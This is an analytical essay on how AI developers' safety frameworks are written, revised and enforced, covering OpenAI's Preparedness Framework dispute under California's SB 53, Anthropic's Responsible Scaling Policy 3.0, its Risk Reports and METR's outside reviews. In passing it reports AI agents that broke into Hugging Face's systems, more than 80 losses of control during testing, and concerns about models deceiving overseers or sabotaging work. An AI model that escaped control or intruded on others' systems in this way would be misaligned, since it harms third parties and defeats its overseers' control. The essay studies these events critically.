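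The Midas Project read the duty as depending on one finding, which OpenAI had already made. OpenAI read it as also requiring a finding of long-range autonomy, which the company had no definitive way to make. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy among the areas for which the company was still developing evaluations. To assess it in GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

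OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof. In 2025, it applied its biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system was dangerous, but this time it treated a lack of demonstrated autonomy as enough to go without the safeguards. The framework's wording evidently allowed either approach.

Several outside readers thought the clause was clear. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 text, had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. But it also concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because the framework specified so little about the level of assurance.

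OpenAI's interpretation makes some practical sense. A model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to carry out a sabotage campaign, and the engineers who would build safeguards against one may be more useful elsewhere. But that was a reason to put the condition in the framework beforehand, which would have taken one sentence and no advance in the science of testing. As the Midas Project argued, even if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

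The ambiguity also makes it hard to tell a clarification from an amendment, so a company with vague text can loosen a commitment and call the change an interpretation. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a material change to its framework and justify it within 30 days. OpenAI had changed nothing if it was only explaining what its framework already meant, but if the Midas Project was right, the system card had effectively introduced an exception.

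There is apparently no public ruling on the dispute. The California Attorney General's office, which enforces the law, told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework could settle the clause's meaning for later models, but not for this one.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. The lawsuit therefore does not show that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

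### What changes when the framework becomes law

SB 53 applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists ten subjects these developers' frameworks must address, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. A developer must describe its approach to each subject but can choose what that approach is. When it releases a new model, it must also publish the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results.

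Vague text now also harms the public by making broken promises harder to prosecute. Before a prosecutor can show that a company broke its promise, she has to show what the promise was. If the text has two reasonable readings, the company can argue in its defense that it followed one of them. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

A later accusation against OpenAI shows the value of more definite wording. It concerns a separate legal document, the company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons (such as biological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company is supposed to assign a tier from one to three in each category, and the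 tier determines the safeguards.

The Midas Project found none of those tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control. In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident" it complied, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the regulations.

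OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, or it may have a case that its other assessments satisfy the law. Even so, outsiders could identify the apparent omission by looking for a tier number from one to three. To judge the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, they had to interpret a clause and then estimate an ability that OpenAI could not measure properly.

But this case also shows why a company's lawyers might prefer a vaguer document. OpenAI published a specific procedure in May, and by September it was accused of breaking the law by not following it. A company that had promised to "assess relevant risks as appropriate" would have been much harder to accuse of that.

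This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the incentive. Suppose a company expects a 10% chance each year of breaking a certain promise. A regulator can prove the breach 80% of the time if the promise is clear and 10% of the time if it is vague. With a fine of $1 million, the company's expected fines are $80,000 a year for the clear promise, $10,000 for the vague one, and nothing if it leaves the promise out.

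SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so none of these amounts would matter much to a company like OpenAI, whose valuation Gallagher put at $730 billion, 730,000 times the maximum fine. Bad publicity, legal costs and the loss of freedom to change plans probably influence the wording more. If legislators raised the fine to $100 million and changed nothing else, the expected cost of the clear promise would rise to $8 million a year and that of the vague one to $1 million. Larger fines would deter breaches but also give companies more reason to promise little.

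Anthropic's behaviour is at least consistent with this incentive. It endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in the policy, where the law did not apply to them in the same way.

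Anthropic may have had a good reason to separate the documents. If any sentence in a safety policy could lead to a lawsuit, staff would probably write it with lawyers and leave out ambitious goals. The public might then learn less about what the company is trying to do. A separate legal document avoids this, but only by making the enforceable promises weaker than those in the safety policy.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces this problem by specifying more of what a developer's framework must contain. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. A signatory therefore can't meet its duties if it leaves out a difficult subject. The code still uses open wording at an important point, since a developer may proceed only if it determines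 that the risks are "acceptable". But the developer has to show its reasoning to a regulator, who can question it before anything goes wrong.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, and auditors will need some criterion to judge a company's conduct against. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test that its framework requires before each release, but if the framework requires "sufficient" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what is sufficient or check only that the company went through some process and recorded its decision. Gallagher similarly argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is so easy to follow.

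Financial auditors avoid this difficulty because the companies they audit do not write the accounting rules. In the United States, a nonprofit board with technical expertise writes them, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher wants something comparable for AI. The policy writer Dean Ball, by contrast, thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive detail is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to choose the best standards. He may be right about many technical requirements, but a legislature could still require companies to state in their frameworks who makes the final decision, which tests come before a release and what happens when the results are unclear.

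OpenAI itself asked for a more specific law after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Engadget, it proposed that California amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This duty would apply whether or not a developer included it in its framework, so it would remove part of the advantage a company gains by writing less.

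### Judging conduct instead of text

Karnofsky replies that critics pay too much attention to the text. He wants companies to compete on the quality of their actual risk assessments and safety work, and he doubts that anyone can write a policy that would make a company safe if nobody there cared about safety. He thinks outside pressure could help with an indifferent company, but only if people respond to what it does. On this view, a critic who studies the wording of one clause in OpenAI's framework might do more good by finding out how well the company monitors its models.

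California's lawsuit partly supports him. The state can argue that the attack on Hugging Face was a nuisance without first deciding what "sufficiently minimize" means. OpenAI could be liable for letting its agents break into another company's computers, however vague its framework is.

But the complaint also relies on OpenAI's own statements. The California Attorney General alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts this, OpenAI's specific assurances will have helped the state show that the company's conduct was misleading. The state would find it harder to make this allegation against a company that had promised only to be careful.

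Outsiders also need to see a company's conduct before they can judge it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says its subpoenas produced mostly public material and redacted messages. If these allegations are accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoena power could not get a full account, and a customer or journalist would be able to learn far less.

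Outsiders can learn little about the worst risks from a company's good record, because catastrophes are rare even at careless companies. Suppose a careful company has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The probability of getting through five years without a catastrophe is about 99.5% (0.999⁵) for the careful company and about 77% (0.95⁵) for the careless one. Someone who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either type should, after five years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it is careful at only about 56%.

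Defenders can reply that people should look at a company's precautions as well as its accidents, and that they can learn a good deal from smaller incidents. That is a better test, since an outsider would learn much more from 80 losses of control than from five years without a catastrophe. But outsiders can use it only if the company has to report those incidents and let somebody examine its precautions. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but how well this works depends on how an incident is defined. If a company can decide for itself what counts as critical, the reporting rules have the same problem as a vague commitment.

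## Replacing fixed thresholds with published goals and risk reports

A company can leave its choice of safeguards open while specifying exactly what it will publish, how often, and who will review it. Outsiders can then read about the safeguards it chose, compare them with those of other companies, and object to bad ones, without having to predict the choices. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the main attempt to run a safety framework this way.

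### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund took this to imply that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The commitment was therefore always conditional, although many readers missed this.

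Version 3.0 drops the commitment. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did less. It now starts with safeguards it thinks it can achieve alone, and promises stronger ones only if its rivals have them or it is clearly ahead.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Exact or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, unless rivals lack equivalent ones | Delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals can show strong safety and it can't yet match them | Open, because Anthropic judges whether either condition holds |
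| Existing safeguards | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | Fairly exact |
| Later safety levels | Requirements for two levels beyond current models, never clearly defined | A "strong argument" that risk is low | Open |
| Security against state-backed theft | Anthropic's own requirement | A recommendation to the industry | Refers to a RAND standard, but not binding |
| Safety goals | No Roadmap | A public Roadmap with progress updates | Exact duty to publish, but Anthropic can change the goals |
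| Risk assessment | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months | Exact timing and topics, open conclusions |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | A public review if a model is very capable and Anthropic has redacted the report heavily | Exact procedure, open trigger |

For each dangerous capability, the policy now contains a list of safeguards for Anthropic and a more demanding list for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". For AI that could dramatically speed up research, Anthropic plans to try unconventional security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and get better at finding jailbreaks. It also plans to log all its critical development work so that AI can search the logs for suspicious behaviour. Under the industry recommendation,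 which concerns results, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a major government or the developer's own chief executive could use the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic could finish every project on its own list and still be unable to make that argument.

Version 3.0 also merged two thresholds for automated research into one. Anthropic had just applied the lower threshold to Claude Opus 4.6, and had promised that at this threshold it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund point out that it no longer promises this, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

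One new promise could make Anthropic stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard, and could match that safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

### What Anthropic has to report

The policy is most exact about Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The reports must always cover internal models that carry out large-scale research without human help. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model, it must publish a discussion within 30 days of how the model changes the analysis in the last report.

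In each report, Anthropic must give its evidence about what the models can do, describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose where its practice departed from the previous report and which Roadmap goals it missed. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because competitors would create that risk anyway, it must compare itself with those competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

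An outsider can check many of these duties by seeing whether Anthropic published on time and covered the required topics, but can't check the conclusions this way. Even if Anthropic reported that the risk was high, it could continue unless it was clearly ahead or its competitors all had better safety measures.

Anthropic has to obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions remove so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. For now, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. A heavily redacted report on a slightly weaker model therefore needs no such review. Anthropic decides how capable the model is, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decides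 whether the redactions remove that much.

Once both conditions hold, the procedure is exact again. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess both the reasoning and the redactions, and they can publish anything except confidential information.

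### How publication could change what a company does

Karnofsky wanted the Roadmap's goals to be ambitious but achievable. He compares the company to a runner who will run a faster 5K by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for the world record. He thinks the highest levels of the old policy were like world records.

Some of the goals Anthropic announced in February are easier for outsiders to check than others. One was to publish proposed laws that become stricter as risk increases, and anyone can check whether that document exists. Another was to launch "moonshot" security projects, which Anthropic could do without making anything more secure. A third was to introduce "a number of systematic measures" to make Claude follow its constitution, the public document describing how Anthropic wants it to behave. That goal includes no number, so readers have to wait for Anthropic's account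 of what it did.

Karnofsky relies on embarrassment and bad performance reviews to make people pursue such goals, and he has some experience to support this. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. To write it, staff had to gather information from across the company, which showed them where the safeguards were weakest. Later, when someone wanted to change the filters or exempt a customer, a colleague would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. They could still make the change, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish. This is one insider's account, but the mechanism is plausible. It doesn't require a capability threshold, but an exact publication schedule matters because staff must expect another update.

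Companies may also find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous if doing so no longer triggers an automatic pause. Hypothetically, suppose 20 of every 100 models cross a dangerous threshold, and a company that must pause those models admits 40% of the crossings. It pauses 8 models and wrongly clears 12. If the company only had to publish a report, and therefore admitted 90% of the crossings, it would report 18 models and wrongly clear 2, but none would be automatically paused.

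Readers can trust a reassuring report much more when there is no automatic pause. About 2% of the models the company clears are then dangerous (2 of 82), compared with about 13% (12 of 92) with the pause. But an honest report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. To stop as many dangerous models as the automatic pause did, the company or a government has to act on at least 8 of the 18 reports that admit danger, or about 44%.

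Karnofsky also hopes that a good report from one company will push others to match it, though he admits that nothing in version 3.0 forces a company to write a good one.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic's main reason was competition. The total danger from AI depends on every developer, so Anthropic argues that if the careful ones stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It says the careful ones would also lose influence on policy and the ability to do safety research on leading models. This argument is strongest when the leading developers are close together, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes them as close. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months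 ahead of Chinese models. But the argument assumes that Anthropic does more good by staying at the front than harm by speeding up the race, and Anthropic benefits commercially from believing this. The argument also supports regulation, which could slow all developers together. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own argument required.

Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had:

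1. It could have kept the promise and paused when its safeguards were not ready. It would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost the ability to do safety research on the strongest models.
2. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. It would then have had a reason to play down its own share of the risk.
3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures to compensate.

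They prefer the third option for its honesty. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they think it gave up less with the change than it appears. They also value the reports on internal models, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

Their support is qualified. They were rather negative about version 3.0 at first, and they still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and might have prompted governments to act, but a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds unacceptable danger and then justifies the release would not have the same effect. They also suggest that Anthropic could have made more firm promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a set capability.

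Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Version 3.0 is better than vague wording in that readers can tell that Anthropic doesn't promise to protect its models against state-backed thieves.

Critics asked why Anthropic couldn't publish the Risk Reports and the Roadmap while keeping the promise to pause. Karnofsky answers that staff need to know which plan to follow. They would have had one plan of achievable goals and another of whatever would keep the risk very low, he says, and the company would have had to tell them emphatically to follow the first. He sees less conflict between a promise to pause and Risk Reports, but thinks the people writing the reports would constantly feel pressure to conclude that no pause was necessary.

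Karnofsky says the prospect of a pause put enormous pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, but he also says he doesn't believe any leading developer would really pause for long because of such a policy. If everyone had shared that belief, the threshold should not have created that pressure. The two claims are consistent if publicly breaking its promise to pause would itself have seriously harmed Anthropic. But then the promise did have some force, which the company gave up when it removed it.

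### Who grades the reports

Williams and Freund mainly object that, under the new measures, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They say the company will effectively be "grading its own homework". Karnofsky replies that outsiders can read Anthropic's work too. His reply holds for an argument printed in full, but readers can't assess evidence that Anthropic has removed or never looked for.

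Anthropic requires external review only at a very high level of capability because, it says, no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such review. Karnofsky adds that a reviewer with access to secrets would have great power over the company. If the reviewer was unreasonable, Anthropic would have little recourse, because it had chosen the reviewer and couldn't discuss the private details in public. He wanted Anthropic to get some practice with external review before making a promise it could not easily keep.

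He also expected the late requirement to make Anthropic start practising early and to show potential reviewers that there would be work for them. But he concedes that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and attributes its current level partly to the company running out of time to refine it. The rewrite took a year, so that is an odd reason for leaving such an important condition so high.

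Mowshowitz objects more generally that version 3.0 is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the most important parts are the duties to publish Risk Reports and maintain a Roadmap, and the requirement that senior people approve big advances in capability. He thinks nothing else in the text is likely to restrain the company much. He also cites a test from Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, under which Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company does not, at least while it is ahead, meet the rules it recommends for everyone.

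Karnofsky expects a company with sincere employees to do more with realistic goals. Both views may be right. A goal can help sincere employees get resources, but an outsider can't tell from its text whether those employees will still be at the company, or still have influence, in two years.

### Danger that rises without an alarm

Chris Painter of METR has warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A threshold forces a decision when it is crossed. With regular reports, each may describe a slightly worse situation than the last, and readers who accepted one report will find it hard to explain why the next is different.

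Suppose the risk from a company's models grows by 50% between reports, which come out every six months. After three years and six increases, the risk is about 11 times as high (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4), although no report contained a dramatic change. If the company had set a ceiling at five times the original risk, it would have reached the ceiling after two years (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

Version 3.0 partly protects against this, because Anthropic has to assess the absolute level of risk in every report and admit when it is significant, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. But the policy requires Anthropic to describe how its safeguards have changed since the previous report, not since the first, so a reader who wants to see the full change has to compare the reports.

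Karnofsky can reply that the old thresholds were poor warning signs, as the ambiguous results in biology showed. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a developer would cross a single threshold early enough to prevent the danger but late enough to convince governments. This is a good argument against expecting a threshold to persuade governments, but a weaker one against using a threshold to make the company itself stop and decide, as the ASL-3 threshold did.

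A developer could also combine the reports with a ceiling on risk. Anthropic already rates each kind of risk in words. It could commit in advance to halting new training if any rating is above "low", until its board and an outside reviewer agree to resume. The ratings would still involve judgement, and the company would again face pressure to choose one low enough to avoid a halt, but it would have to make an explicit decision at some point.

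### The first nine months

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with the new policy in February. According to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it published the second on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit. The second report is 186 pages long.

Two of the four risk ratings got worse. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", the kind of small step that Painter's objection concerns. It also raised the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its use of classifiers, evidently the one on its contractors' platforms. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was noticeably less confident in it.

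The classifier gap is evidence both for and against the new system. Anthropic publicly disclosed an embarrassing failure and corrected an assessment that had been too favourable. But the gap already existed in February, and the first report omitted it because Anthropic had not noticed it. A company can be candid and still publish a wrong rating. An outside reviewer might have found the gap earlier by asking for a list of every place where people could use the models and which filters ran there.

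The reports also go out of date quickly. The August edition covers events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like quite a while.

Anthropic recorded the Roadmap's goal for finding jailbreaks as complete in October, but the company itself ran the comparison with outside bounty hunters. Even when a goal is well specified, readers still have to take the company's word that it was met.

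Outside reviews began before the policy required any. In March, METR (2026) published its review of a separate Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's May review (2026), which criticised the staff survey, covered the automated research section of the February Risk Report. In both cases METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble a revised version, so a review can lead to a better report as well as criticism. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers for the May review saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

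This supports Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would practise early. But METR's reviews of the two Risk Reports each covered only one of the four kinds of risk, and Anthropic could have declined them. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR examined the August report more closely than any earlier one. In late October, Mowshowitz summarised METR's position as questioning the Risk Report's method while agreeing that the risk was low. METR published its full findings on 5 November, 83 days after the report came out. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but METR's review also involved about 11 weeks of analysing internal data and interviewing employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development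 amid slowdown calls*.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

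Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The reviewers could give their overall conclusions about risk and say whether the redactions mattered, and they listed the kinds of evidence they could not discuss. Readers therefore learned that important evidence was missing, but had to trust METR about what it showed.

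Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

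His argument is reasonable, and it shows a limit of public reporting. A company can describe a failed filter without helping anyone build a weapon, but if it publishes evidence that its research is accelerating, a competitor may learn how to accelerate too. Public reporting is therefore least effective for the risk to which Anthropic's policy now assigns its highest threshold. A government reviewer, or several independent reviewers who could check one another, would help more here than a longer public report.

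METR is fairly independent by the standards in Anthropic's policy. Scripps News reports that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. It still needs their cooperation for this kind of review. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers the same access as employees, which McCandlish describes as separate from the 11-week assessment. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the arrangement but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

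### Crossing a threshold that no longer forces a pause

In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, a finding that Karnofsky had worried the company would be under pressure to avoid. Williams and Freund point out that in version 3.0, this threshold used the same measure that Anthropic had earlier used for AI R&D-5, one of the levels that people expected to require a pause.

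This is the best evidence so far that a company will be more candid once a finding has no automatic penalty. Anthropic could have said the measurement was too uncertain, since METR's calculation from its August figures came out just below 2. Anthropic also didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, so it could have waited.

But Anthropic was under other pressures too. It was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons not to hide a known risk from investors. Zinner compared three versions of its filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it admitted that this had already happened. On 10 November, five days after METR's publication, it announced the determination. By then, Ajeya Cotra of METR had said publicly that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

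The way Anthropic announced it also fits badly with a policy that relies on public disclosure. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. Anthropic promised further reports. The last Risk Report came out in mid-August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

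The finding may not make an external review compulsory. In version 3.0, the summary of Anthropic's plans for this threshold includes externally reviewed Risk Reports. But the detailed provision applies to a heavily redacted report that covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic based its finding on models it had not yet built. A company could use that difference to avoid a review. Adding a sentence that says the company-wide finding is enough to require a review would remove the doubt.

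Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Later that month, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and, according to Freedom Bunker, held back general releases of new frontier models until it was better at flagging misuse. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if he was not satisfied by January. Version 3.0 required such a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead or all its relevant competitors had stronger safety measures. Anthropic therefore slowed down without having promised to pause, but it chose the length of the delay and can end it when it likes.

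### Whether other developers follow

In October, in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended Anthropic's record by appealing to what he calls the race to the top, in which a leading company shows that it can build AI responsibly and others then have to meet the higher standard. Risk Reports are supposed to work in the same way, so they depend on other companies copying them.

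In March, Williams and Freund wrote that no other leading developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with its models. They hoped that others would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but worried that companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. No other major developer appears to have adopted both documents since then.

Competitors may already record much of the same information. Williams and Freund note that California's SB 53 calls for quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that the European code of practice requires a similar safety report. But the companies send these reports to regulators, so a journalist or a customer can't compare them with Anthropic's 186 pages and ask why one developer found a problem that another did not mention.

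## Whether revisions have tightened or loosened the commitments

Defenders of flexible policies expect companies to both tighten and loosen their safety commitments as they learn, while critics expect most revisions to favour the company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have together revised their safety frameworks at least eleven times, enough to compare both predictions with the texts.

The table below compares the old and new versions of each substantive clause. A change is "looser" if the developer could comply with the new text while doing less or acting later, and "tighter" if it would have to do more or act sooner. It is "clearer" if the new text mainly settles what the old one meant. "Moved" means that the developer moved the subject to another document, and "mixed" means that the change loosened the clause in some ways and tightened it in others. The last column shows whether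 the old clause was exact, meaning that informed readers would mostly agree on whether the developer had kept it, or vague, meaning that they could reasonably disagree.

Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of all revisions, usually with reasons. Anthropic also links to marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates, but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most.

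| Revision | Old text | New text | Change | Old clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every three months | Tests every six months | Looser | Exact |
| 2.0 | Sixfold buffer in tests, 1% of computing power for drawing out abilities | "Informal estimates", effort to match likely attackers | Looser | Exact |
| 2.0 | Ability to replicate autonomously triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers more tests | Looser | Exact |
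| 2.0 | Tests specified in advance | "Affirmative case" that a model is far from thresholds | Mixed | Exact |
| 2.0 | Detailed ASL-3 controls | Overall standards to meet | Looser | Exact |
| 2.0 | Exception for an extreme emergency | Exception if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Looser | Vague |
| 2.0 | No threshold for AI research | New threshold | Tighter | None |
| 2.0 | No formal reports on capabilities and safeguards | Both reports required | Tighter | None |
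| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests in advance | Reconsider thresholds at each upgrade | Looser | Exact |
| 2.1 | No threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | New threshold | Tighter | None |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Looser | Vague |
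| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay only in stated conditions, with new public reports | Mixed | Vague |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI that can "compress two years" of progress into one | Double the pace of AI progress, not of researchers' output | Clearer | Vague |
| 3.2, April 2026 | No power for the Trust to request outside review | The Trust can request it | Tighter | None |
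| 3.3, May 2026 | "Significantly help" expert teams cause harm "far beyond" COVID-19 | "Functionally substitute" for rare experts, harm comparable to COVID-19 | Mixed | Vague |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Double the rate of progress expected without AI's help | Also double the fastest past rate | Looser | Vague |
| 3.4 | Unredacted Risk Reports for all regular-clearance staff | For at least 200 employees | Looser | Exact |
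| 3.4 | Reports must cover very recent activity | Coverage may end 30 days before publication | Looser | Exact |
| 3.4 | No duty to disclose redactions | Disclose each one | Tighter | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only if risk after safeguards is Medium or lower | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk | Mixed | Vague |
| April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Other policies cover it | Moved | Vague |
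| April 2025 | Autonomy and nuclear risks are tracked | Both become research topics without thresholds | Looser | Vague |
| April 2025 | No clause on rivals | "We may adjust our requirements" | Looser | None |
| April 2025 | No separate report on safeguards | New report | Tighter | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No condition about rivals | Adoption may depend on what other developers adopt | Looser | None |
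| February 2025 | No approach to deceptive models | Monitoring for models that might deceive their overseers | Tighter | None |
| September 2025 | No threshold for manipulation | New threshold | Tighter | None |
| September 2025 | Safety review before outside release | Also for large-scale internal use of models that automate research | Tighter | Vague |

### What the count suggests

Of the 28 changes, 13 loosened the developers' frameworks, nine tightened them, four had mixed effects, one clarified them and one moved a subject elsewhere. Developers mostly tightened their frameworks by adding duties and loosened them by revising existing duties. Eighteen changes altered an existing clause, and eleven of those loosened it, while only one clearly tightened it. Of the ten additions, eight tightened the framework.

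Eleven of the twelve corrections to the companies' early rules loosened them. Defenders can say that companies wrote those rules with little experience, corrected the ones that didn't work and added new ones as they discovered new dangers. But if the early rules were honest guesses, some should have turned out too lenient. If each error was equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least eleven of twelve corrections would loosen the rules is about 0.3% (13 ÷ 4,096). This calculation overstates the case, because five of the eleven came from a single rewrite, Anthropic's version 2.0, and so were not independent. Anthropic may also have deliberately made its first rules too strict, in which case later corrections would tend to loosen them.

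The totals also depend on how one divides the changes. If version 2.0's new testing interval, new test methods and less detailed ASL-3 controls count as a single move away from prescriptive rules, the number of looser changes falls from 13 to 11. The rows also differ greatly in importance. Version 3.0, which replaced the central promise of Anthropic's policy, has one row, and so does the question of which employees may read an unredacted report.

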